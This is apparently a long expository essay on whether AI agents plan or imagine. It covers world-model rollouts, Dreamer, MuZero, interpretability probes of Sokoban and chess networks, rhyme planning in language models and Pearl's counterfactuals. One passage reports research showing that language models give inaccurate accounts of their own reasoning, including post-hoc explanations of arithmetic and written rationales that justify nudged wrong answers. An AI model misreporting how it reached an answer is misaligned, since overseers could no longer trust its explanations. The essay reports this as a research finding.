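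The researchers then gave the agent a poor model. In its rollouts, boxes vanished or appeared twice, and the errors grew with each step. The agent still performed as well as it had with the accurate model and finished slightly ahead, which Weber and colleagues suspect was luck. They also tested a more conventional planner that chose actions by their predicted returns, without the network that processes the rollouts. It did about as well as the standard model-free agent when its model was accurate, but its performance collapsed with the poor model. The imagination-augmented agent had apparently learned to use the early part of a rollout and disregard the rest.

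Results were more mixed in a simplified version of Pacman, where a single world model served five tasks that rewarded different things, such as hunting ghosts or avoiding them. In the hunting task, the imagination-augmented agent scored 334, the control agent 33, and the standard agent −35. In the regular game, the control agent scored 919, the imagination-augmented agent 859, and the standard agent 192. Extra computation without simulation accounted for the whole improvement in the regular game.

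The second agent, the Imagination-based Planner, could also decide when to simulate (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Learning model-based planning from scratch*). At each step, a "manager" network chose between acting and simulating one more action. A second network proposed the action, the world model predicted its result, and a memory stored everything so far. The agent had to steer a spaceship to its mothership through the gravity of five planets. It steered better when the researchers allowed it more simulated actions, and it did best when it could start a new simulation from the real situation instead of always continuing the latest one.

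Pascanu and colleagues then penalized the agent for each simulated action. It simulated less as the penalty rose, and when the penalty was high it stopped simulating and steered worse. This agent is more like a person deciding whether a choice is worth thinking about than MuZero is, because MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations.

### Learning when to look ahead

*Train An Imaginative Agent*, from October 2026, returns to the problem of when to simulate. The researchers first trained the agent's picture-generating network, which has 14 billion parameters, on expert solutions with a picture after every action. They then tested the agent on harder versions of four tasks: navigating a maze, playing Sokoban, playing Pacman, and pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position. The agent saw the real environment only once every five actions. Its success rates were as follows.

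| Task | Trained without pictures | Using its own pictures | Using true pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 23% | 40% | 69% |
| Sokoban | 2% | 40% | 43% |
| Pacman | 1% | 37% | 81% |
| Block pushing | 1% | 18% | 47% |

The agent's own pictures helped in every task. Outside Sokoban, true pictures helped much more, so errors in the agent's predictions still limited its performance. But when the agents saw the maze every three moves, the agent with pictures solved 59 percent of mazes, while Qwen3-VL, a different network that the researchers trained to output only actions, solved 85 percent.

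The researchers also taught the agent two ways of considering alternatives. In "branching", it simulates the immediate result of a different action at some point in its plan, rejects that action, and continues with the plan. The researchers call these branches counterfactual, but they are interventional predictions, because they concern what will happen if the agent makes a move still open to it. In "forward thinking", the agent simulates two complete plans and compares them. On two-box puzzles in which a careless push causes trouble much later, forward thinking raised success from 22 to 60 percent. It did not help with four boxes, where success went from 27 to 24 percent.

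At this stage the agent was copying demonstrations that specified when to consider an alternative. The researchers then trained it further on three-box puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. Before this training, the forward-thinking agent compared two plans on about 79 percent of the test puzzles, often without first judging whether the first plan would work. Afterwards it did so on about 31 percent, and only when it predicted that its first plan would fail. When the researchers carried out the rejected plans, at least 95 percent did fail. The agent's success rate rose from 30 to 41 percent, even though it simulated fewer moves per puzzle (22 instead of 28).

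The agent trained to branch improved more, from 30 to 50 percent. It had already branched on most puzzles, and that share hardly changed, but it branched more often at points where a wrong push would make the puzzle unsolvable. It had learned how to branch from the demonstrations, and the reward for success improved its choice of when to do so.

Agents without this kind of training often use a simulator poorly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that process text and images. Before acting, each model could try out actions in an exact copy of its environment, so the simulator made no errors. The tasks included Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake and controlling a robot arm.

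Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator at least once in almost every case, GPT-5 in 21 percent, and the smallest Qwen model in 7 percent. Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged, and raised that of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini by only one or two percentage points. GPT-5 gained more on some tasks, such as the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent. When the researchers instructed the models to simulate every action before taking it, average performance fell on every task.

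Qian and colleagues found that the models misread simulated results or kept replanning without making progress. Models that consulted the simulator more often also succeeded less often, although harder problems could cause both. The models were given instructions and examples but were not trained with the simulator. OpenAI has since released newer models than GPT-5, so the figures may be out of date. The results still show that an accurate simulator is of little use to an agent that cannot tell what to simulate or how to use the result.

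### What lookahead contributes

MuZero trains extensively with its own simulator. To find out what the search contributes, Hamrick and colleagues removed it from different stages of MuZero's training and testing. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, small-board Go and the control of simulated bodies. The table gives median scores, scaled so that an untrained policy scores 0 and the complete MuZero scores 100.

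| Where the agent used the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the policy better targets to learn from and led the agent into more useful situations. In a separate comparison, Hamrick and colleagues took fully trained agents and switched off search for the final test, which lowered the agents' performance by about 7 percentage points. Search during the final test helped strongly only in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum.

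More search could even hurt performance. When trained agents ran 625 simulations per move, many more than in training, their median score fell by 4.7 points. Replacing the learned model with the real game improved the median by only about 2 points. A different search method, which tried every move in turn, performed very badly even with the real game as its simulator, because the learned value function was unreliable for moves that the policy would rarely choose. So a planner with a perfect world model can still choose badly if it misjudges how good the predicted outcomes are.

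Pictures helped the 2026 agent in Sokoban more than these results would suggest, but that agent had to commit to five moves before it could see the board again, while MuZero sees the board after every move. An agent that can look often has less need to predict. The imagination-augmented agents of 2017 also saw the board after every move, but they used rollouts during both training and testing, so we can't tell from their lead over the model-free agents which use mattered more.

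### Practising inside the model

If simulation is most useful for training, an agent could do all of its simulating during training. This is called background planning. The classic method is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced around 1990. A Dyna agent acts in the real environment, learns from the result, and uses the same result to improve its world model. It then runs the model to generate extra experience and learns from that as if it were real.

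One common version keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), that estimate the total reward from taking action a in state s. After each real or simulated step, it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the action's value as calculated from this step and the current estimate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the cup robot's estimate for the fast push starts at 0 and α is 0.1. A simulated fall, worth −20, moves the estimate to −2. A simulated success, worth 10, then moves it to −0.8. After thousands of simulated pushes, the estimate stays near 1, and if the robot doesn't discount later rewards, the estimate for starting with a slow push stays near 6.5. The robot can now choose the slow push by comparing two numbers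 in a table, without further simulation, and it may have broken very few real cups while learning.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived the approach for deep neural networks in 2018. Their paper *World Models* showed that an agent can train entirely inside simulations generated by its own model. In one experiment, an agent learned to dodge fireballs in a simulated version of the video game *Doom* and then used the same policy in the actual game.

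DreamerV3, the third generation of Dreamer, does this on a larger scale. It starts from a state in its recorded experience, and its actor and world model continue from there for 16 simulated steps. Hafner and colleagues calculate the return from each step, working backwards from the last:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward and vₜ is the critic's estimate of the total reward to come. The factor cₜ is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it predicts that the episode ends. The weight λ sets how much the calculation relies on the rest of the rollout rather than the critic's estimate. At the last step, the return is the critic's estimate, which accounts for the reward expected after the simulation stops, so simulations of 16 steps can train an agent for a game that lasts thousands of steps.

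Training then compares each return with the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 4 points from the cup's starting position. If two simulated slow pushes earn 8 points, training makes slow pushes more likely, and if a simulated fast push ends in a fall, it makes fast pushes less likely. The actor also gets a small bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on finding diamonds in Minecraft, which requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items in a randomly generated world and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent they trained found diamonds without seeing any human play, while none of the other algorithms in their comparison found any. Each agent trained on one graphics processor for nine days. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent had also found diamonds, but it learned from recordings of human play and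 needed 720 processors for nine days. Dreamer also outperformed MuZero on the Atari games with much less computation. On a version of the Atari test that allows only two hours of play, EfficientZero, which does use tree search, scored highest, but other differences in its training make the comparison difficult.

DreamerV3 alternates between acting in the game and training on simulations, whereas Dreamer 4 never acted in the game during training. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, according to Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024, since updated). Its policy first learned to copy the players and then improved by practising inside the model. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. It also beat agents that had only learned to copy people, so it learned something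 from simulated practice that it had not learned from copying.

### Dreamer does not look ahead when it acts

Dreamer uses simulated action to train its policy, not to choose each move as it plays. In their paper on DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues state that the agent selects its actions in the real environment "without lookahead planning". *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) likewise explains that Dreamer agents train a policy through imagination "rather than planning at each step". The introduction to the DreamerV3 paper can be misread on this point. Hafner and colleagues write there that the world model predicts the outcomes of potential actions, the critic judges them, and the actor chooses actions to reach the best ones, which sounds like a program that plays out its possible moves before making one.

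Dreamer runs part of its world model as it acts, but only to keep track of the actual situation. While acting, it does not predict the results of a fast push and a slow one and compare them.

If a Dreamer-trained robot pushes a cup slowly, it does so because earlier simulated falls changed its policy, not because it simulated a fall just before pushing. A planner may push the cup just as slowly, but the two robots would differ if the situation changed. If someone doubled the penalty for breaking a cup, a planner that received the new penalty could use it in its next calculation, while a Dreamer policy would need more training before its behaviour changed.

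Engineers could build a planner that uses Dreamer's world model to look ahead before each action. The agent would have the same model but use it differently. Having a world model therefore doesn't show that an agent imagines the results of its actions before it acts.

### Mental practice and mental simulation in people

People also learn from simulated actions. In mental practice, someone imagines performing a physical action, such as throwing a ball, and later performs it better. Hamrick suggests that Dyna-like methods could explain this, and relates it to the broader puzzle of "learning by thinking", which is how thought can improve behaviour without new information. On one hypothesis, people use a model of the world to train habits that later operate without it. The cup robot's table of values shows how this could work. The simulated pushes add no information to what the model already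 contains, but they update the table so that the robot can act on it immediately.

Decision-time methods have human counterparts too. Hamrick relates tree search to the way people choose moves in board games. In the mental rotation experiments of the 1970s, people compared two objects by imagining one turning. Hamrick describes this as choosing a sequence of actions that produces mental images. Psychologists also study how people decide whether to plan, and treat the decision as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Planning with the Imagination-based Planner involved a similar trade-off when it was penalized for running simulations.

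The resemblance is weaker in the number and quality of the simulations. Most of the planners Hamrick reviewed needed many fast and fairly accurate simulations for a single decision, while people seem to manage with a handful of slow, incomplete ones. The imagination-augmented agent narrowed this gap a little, though it still simulated far more steps than anybody pictures while solving a puzzle. To solve a Sokoban puzzle, it needed about 1,400 simulated steps, while tree search with a nearly perfect model needed about 25,000 for the same success rate.

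Mental practice is the better comparison for Dreamer. A basketball player who has mentally rehearsed a free throw many times may picture nothing while taking it, but she was still imagining when she rehearsed. Likewise, Dreamer could still be imagining during training even though it doesn't look ahead when it acts. If constructive imagining is a process, as Nicholas Wiltsher's account implies, it happens when the process runs, which for Dreamer is between its actions in the game. But the basketball player can also stop before an unusual shot and picture how it might go. A trained Dreamer agent has no step for this in its procedure for choosing actions, although its world model could run such a simulation.

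## Planning without a separate simulator

A trained Dreamer agent has a world model that it does not run before acting. Some other networks were built without a world model or a search procedure, yet they behave as if they had looked ahead. Their code doesn't show whether they do, because it only describes how to multiply and add numbers learned in training. Researchers have therefore looked for planning in the networks' behaviour and, more recently, in their internal activity.

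### A Sokoban player that benefits from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained a model-free agent to play Sokoban. Its network keeps a grid of activity that lines up with the board. The version that usually did best processes each board three times before moving. The design does not require the agent to predict the next board or compare moves. After a billion steps of practice, it solved 99 percent of test puzzles. The imagination-augmented agent of 2017, which runs rollouts, solved 84 percent when the team retrained it for comparison.

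Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects. They considered a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly, and were reluctant to deny that it was planning just because it lacked an explicit simulation. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from limited data, and do better with more time to think. Their agent had practised on puzzles with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on puzzles with seven. To test the effect of time, the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle. The board did not change, so the network received no new information, but its success on medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting.

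The benefit from waiting suggests that the network may be planning, but it doesn't show what the network does with the time. The network might be comparing routes, or it might just need a few more rounds to combine many rules of thumb into an answer.

### Reading a plan and editing it

To find out, researchers use two tests. The first is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the activity contains that information. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself.

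Even a simple probe can mislead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs far in advance, but counting in twos takes no planning. A probe may also detect information that the network never uses. The second test is therefore an *intervention*, in which researchers edit the network's activity and check whether its behaviour changes as the supposed plan implies.

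Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both tests to an agent of the type Guez and colleagues had designed. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Another predicted the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto that square. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer of the network keeps for the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so they were not simply solving the puzzle themselves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

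These paths grew while the network was processing a single board. They extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some puzzles the arrows first traced a shorter route that would not work, then changed to a longer one or sent a box to a different target. These examples were hand-picked, but an average over 1,000 puzzles supports them. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved. The earlier result may therefore be explained by the network improving its plan during the wait. The agent also began to benefit from waiting at about the stage of training when the probes could first read its plans well.

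Bush and colleagues tested the intervention on 400 puzzles designed to have a short route and a longer one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of the walking puzzles and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 percent of the pushing puzzles. With random edits of similar size, it did so in 27.8 percent of the walking puzzles and 4.1 percent of the pushing puzzles. Editing the first layer had a much weaker effect on pushing, with a rate of 56.2 percent against 31.5 percent for random edits.

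The researchers reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, which may have worked like a wall across the short route. The success rates are therefore clearer evidence that this activity guides the agent than that the agent formed a complete new plan. But in the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded arrows did move to the long route.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network extends its arrows. The network has separate channels of activity for pushes in different directions, and the connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position. Obstacles produce negative values, which hold a path back. So although the network's training was model-free, it learned part of a transition model and uses it to build routes. The benefit of waiting before acting depends on the puzzle. In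 *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit appeared within 70 million training steps, then kept growing for hard puzzles but shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra time on those.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses each move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version could not, so their results concern positions likely to need look-ahead.

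Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered board, a method called *activation patching*. For most squares, this made little difference. The exceptions included the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity on that square in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the immediate move lands.

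One component of the network often copies information from that future square to the landing square of the immediate move. Deleting this link, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the player's following move with 92 percent accuracy. The interventions show that the network's choice depends on information about a later move. The probe result alone would not show this, because it might only mean that good moves tend to go together.

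Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies greatly with the position. Leela may not act on the result of this look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which Leela "forgets" the solution, and attributes this to learned priors that override its look-ahead.

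### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model could write most of a line of verse and then look for a rhyme, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first strategy improvisation and the second planning.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Anthropic researchers gave the model the first line of a poem, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how the model produced this line, the researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit"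 and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70 percent of cases the line ended with the injected word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans. More generally, the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

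Studies from 2026 disagree about how common this is. Hanna and Ameisen require that a model's representation of a later word both cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it. The largest Qwen-3 model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, met both conditions in short phrases. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant", which helped it choose "an" over "a". In rhyming couplets, the researchers could change the rhyme by editing features at the end of the first line, but the new second lines did not clearly lead towards the new rhyme. They conclude that these models rarely plan several tokens ahead.

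Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude instead that implicit planning is universal, after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They too edited the activity at the end of the first line, for example to replace a rhyme on "-ing" with one on "-ight". They then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to complete what remained. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it restored the original rhyme of an unedited line, so the words before the ending did make the new rhyme more likely.

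The two results can both be right because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the wording helped while they were still steering the model towards the new rhyme, and the steering could have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the steering and the first line, so only the wording could influence the ending. Their result is good evidence that the rhyme influences the line, though the influence may be slight.

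Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe alone can be very misleading. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they studied, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Those two kept relying on the last word of the first line. If that word is "fright", for example, the model can get the sound directly from it when choosing a rhyme.

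All these language models are small or old by late-2026 standards. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so its rarity in a 14-billion-parameter model is weak evidence of how common it is in the largest current models.

### What competence implies

Each of these experiments concerns particular networks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about every agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals, whatever its design or training.

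The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fully visible to the agent, and with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to reach any state from any other. It receives a goal and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If δ is 0.5, it must be at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent.

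Under these conditions, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If the true probability is 0.3 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with δ = 0.5. Even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

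The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the cup is unbreakable and the robot can always put it back. The robot's goal is to make ten fast pushes and win a bet on how often the cup falls. Its first action commits it to either "at most r" falls or "more than r". The cup falls with probability 0.3, so a perfect agent bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 3. An observer who sees the switch at 3 can infer that this probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes the switch comes at 30, which narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but its guaranteed level of competence limits how far off it can be.

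Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that only need to achieve immediate outcomes. A robot whose only goal is to avoid a fall on the next push needs to know that a slow push is safer than a fast one, but not how likely either is to cause a fall. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, if the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe their whole environment.

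None of this shows that the agent runs a model. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the cup example, the observer calculates the probability. The robot only has to place its bets correctly, which it could do with an enormous lookup table listing the right action for every goal and history. The theorem applies to such a table as much as to a network, but a robot using the table simulates nothing when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Having a world model in that broad sense has very little to do with imagining.

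### A process or an episode

The evidence from Sokoban and chess is more relevant because it concerns what happens inside a network while it chooses a move. Whether that process counts as imagining depends on what kind of process imagining is.

Nicholas Wiltsher's process theory is the most favourable to counting hidden planning as imagination. It treats imagining as a way of moving between mental states, so it should not matter whether engineers built a separate simulator or whether the network produces pictures. The Sokoban network moves from a state with part of a route to one with more of it, and sometimes abandons that route for another, which looks like what a person does when working out how to get a sofa through a door.

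But adding up a column of figures is also a process in which one state leads to another, and few people would call it imagining. A process theory needs a condition that distinguishes imaginative transitions from other kinds. To count as imagining, the network's transitions would have to meet that condition and connect mental states. The network's arrows resemble intentions in some respects, because they guide what it does and change when a route fails. Probes and interventions do not settle whether that is enough to make them mental.

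Many people would also expect imagining to involve a simulated episode that unfolds in steps. A person who imagines walking to the station pictures leaving the house, crossing the road and arriving, whereas someone who intends to go there has only the destination in mind. To show that a network simulates an episode, researchers would need to find the intermediate states and show that each one helps produce the next.

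The Sokoban network comes fairly close to imagination. It represents the squares between a box and its target, and it uses what it has learned about the effect of a push to extend a path across them. However, it builds the path from both ends at once, which is more like drawing a route on a map than following it in the mind. The probes of Bush and colleagues decode arrows on individual squares, but they do not show that the network represents the whole board as it would be after, say, the third push.

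In Leela, Jenner and colleagues found strong effects for the player's immediate move and next one, but not for the opponent's reply between them. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. They also found components that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook and seem to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not reached. This is some evidence that Leela simulates a consequence of a move, but not that it simulates a complete sequence of positions.

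The rhyming result is mainly evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores a target word for the end of a line. The model represents "rabbit" at the line break and uses it to choose the words that follow, but Lindsey and colleagues did not show that it simulates those words in advance, and it can plan the ending without doing so.

### When a model writes out the consequences

Some language models write out their reasoning before answering. A model playing Sokoban might write that pushing a box left would trap it in the corner, and then choose to go round. Anyone can read these intermediate steps, but they may not have determined the choice.

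Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But inside the network, one pathway had estimated that the sum was near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have produced the answer. Reasoning that comes before an answer can also be misleading. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards wrong answers often wrote reasoning that justified them. In such cases the model had apparently reached its answer before it wrote the steps that were supposed to lead to it.

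Interventions can test written steps as well as hidden activity. Researchers can change a predicted consequence, for instance so that the box no longer gets stuck, and check whether the model makes a different move. In a similar test, the 2026 Sokoban agent that generates pictures almost always failed when grey frames replaced them, which is evidence that it used them. If changing the written consequences makes no difference to a language model's move, the model may have described a simulated episode, but it did not use that episode to choose the move.

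## Simulating what would have happened instead

The rollouts described so far predict what a push will do, not whether a cup that has already broken would have survived a gentler push. Researchers often call such rollouts "counterfactual". The survey *World Models* describes a driving system that simulates "counterfactual futures" before it commits to a route, and *UWM-JEPA* (2026) uses the word for the question of whether a model's imagined future changes with the planned actions. These are interventional predictions, as are the branches of the 2026 Sokoban agent.

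The wider usage of "counterfactual" has some precedent. In *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls predictions about hypothetical actions "prospective" counterfactuals and questions about what would have happened "retrospective" ones. Only the retrospective ones are counterfactuals in the narrower sense used here.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and gives a typical activity for each.

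| Level | Typical activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing, intervening | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactuals | Imagining, retrospection | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. A drug trial can show how often aspirin works, but researchers cannot go back and withhold the aspirin from a patient who has already taken it.

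Pearl does not limit imagining to the top level of the table, although the word appears only there. The same paper describes people imagining "alternative hypothetical environments for planning and learning", which lets them answer questions such as "What if I act?" and "What if I had acted differently?" The table therefore does not rule out imagination in a planner, which predicts what will happen if it acts. Pearl does place AI planners' knowledge at the level of intervention, though, because they get it by trying out their actions.

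A world model trained on recordings of other people's actions may not reach even that level. Suppose people push a cup fast only when they can feel that it is heavy and stable, and the recordings do not show its weight. The model will learn from these recordings that fast pushes are safe, and will wrongly predict the same for a robot's pushes. To avoid this error, according to *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), the recorded actions must depend only on what the model can also observe, plus some independent variation.

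### The cup that fell

Pearl's procedure for answering a retrospective question has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: use what happened to infer the hidden circumstances.
2. *Action*: change the action in the model and leave everything else alone.
3. *Prediction*: run the changed model under the inferred circumstances.

Suppose the robot pushed the cup fast and the cup fell. To apply the procedure, we need a model of the luck involved. Let u be a single hidden number that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. It might represent how slippery the table was under the cup. The fast push fails if u is below 0.3, and the slow pushes fail if u is below 0.05, which gives the same failure rates as before.

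The fall shows that u was below 0.3. Within that range every value is still equally likely, and the slow pushes would have failed only below 0.05, so

P(slow pushes fail, given that the fast push failed) = 0.05 / 0.3 = 1/6.

The expected return of pushing slowly on that occasion is

5/6 × 10 − 1/6 × 20 − 2 = 3.0.

Before the push, the robot's estimate for the slow pushes was 6.5. Its estimate for this particular cup is lower because the fall is evidence that conditions were unfavorable this time, which would have made slow pushing riskier too.

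But if each action has its own independent luck, a cup falling after a fast push is no evidence about slow pushes, and the answers stay at 0.05 and 6.5. Luck could even be opposite for the two actions, so that the slow pushes fail only when u is above 0.95. A cup that fell after a fast push would then certainly have survived slow ones.

| How luck works | Fast push failed: chance that slow pushes would have failed | Expected return of those slow pushes | Slow pushes failed: chance that a fast push would have failed |
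|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1/6 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.05 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Opposite | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |

In all three versions, fast pushes fail 30 percent of the time and slow ones 5 percent, so a world model trained on pushes would learn the same probabilities and produce the same rollouts in each. More pushes would not help, because the robot can never push the same cup both ways on the same occasion. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that, in general, ordinary records of actions and outcomes do not determine individual counterfactuals, regardless of the model's size or how much data it has. *WhatIf* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, describes the missing information as a joint law. An ordinary model has a separate probability distribution for each action but does not specify how the outcomes of different actions are related.

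Programmers could save the random number that a sample model used to produce the simulated fall and use it again for the slow pushes. The answer would be arbitrary, because they could reassign the random numbers to outcomes for slow pushes alone, keep every probability the same, and get a different counterfactual. Dreamer's encoder infers a latent code from the image after the push, which resembles abduction, but the code represents the result rather than the luck that led to it. Keeping the code while changing the action would leave the cup on the floor.

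Rollouts do limit the possible answers. No matter how luck affects the two pushes, when a fast push has failed, a slow push would also have failed with a probability between 0 and 1/6, so it would have saved the cup with a probability of at least 5/6. Pearl describes a test used in civil courts, which holds a defendant responsible if the injury would, more likely than not, have been avoided but for the defendant's action. By this test, the fast push is always responsible for the fall. But when a slowly pushed cup falls, the robot's rollouts don't narrow the chance that a fast push would also have failed, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

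Sometimes people know enough about a chance event to be certain what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives the example of guessing the result of a coin toss. Neither guess is better, since heads and tails each win half the time. But a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost, because the player knows that guessing doesn't affect how the coin lands.

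### Replaying past episodes

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) used the three-step procedure to train an agent. Its example is Alice, who took the better paid of two jobs and regrets it. She has since learned a lot about both companies, so she can work out how the other job would have gone, and then interpret the warning signs in an interview better next time.

Buesing and colleagues trained an agent on a version of Sokoban in which, at every step, each square had a 90 percent chance of looking empty, whatever was on it. After each attempt, the system inferred the puzzle's starting layout from everything the agent had observed, then simulated ten other attempts at the same puzzle. This method, which they call counterfactually guided policy search, trained a better policy than an otherwise similar method whose model generated new puzzles from scratch, because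 many of the generated puzzles had no solution.

The method relies on a useful fact about averages. If luck is shared, the slow pushes have an expected return of 3.0 on the occasions when a fast push fails and 8.0 on those when it succeeds. Weighted by how often each happens, this gives

0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 8.0 = 6.5,

the ordinary prediction. Averaged over many real episodes, counterfactuals therefore give the same result as forward simulation if the model is perfect. If the model is poor at inventing situations, starting from real ones reduces its errors.

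Buesing and colleagues made the task easier by giving the system the true rules of the game and showing it the hidden layouts while it learned to infer them. Sokoban's rules also involve no chance, so once the system had the layout, it needed no assumptions about luck.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, dealt with environments in which chance affects every step. Their model gives each possible outcome j a score, and the outcome with the highest score happens:

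outcome = the j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the outcome's probability under the chosen action, and gⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With this noise, each outcome occurs with probability pⱼ. To compute a counterfactual, the program infers noise values that fit what happened, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities with those for the other action.

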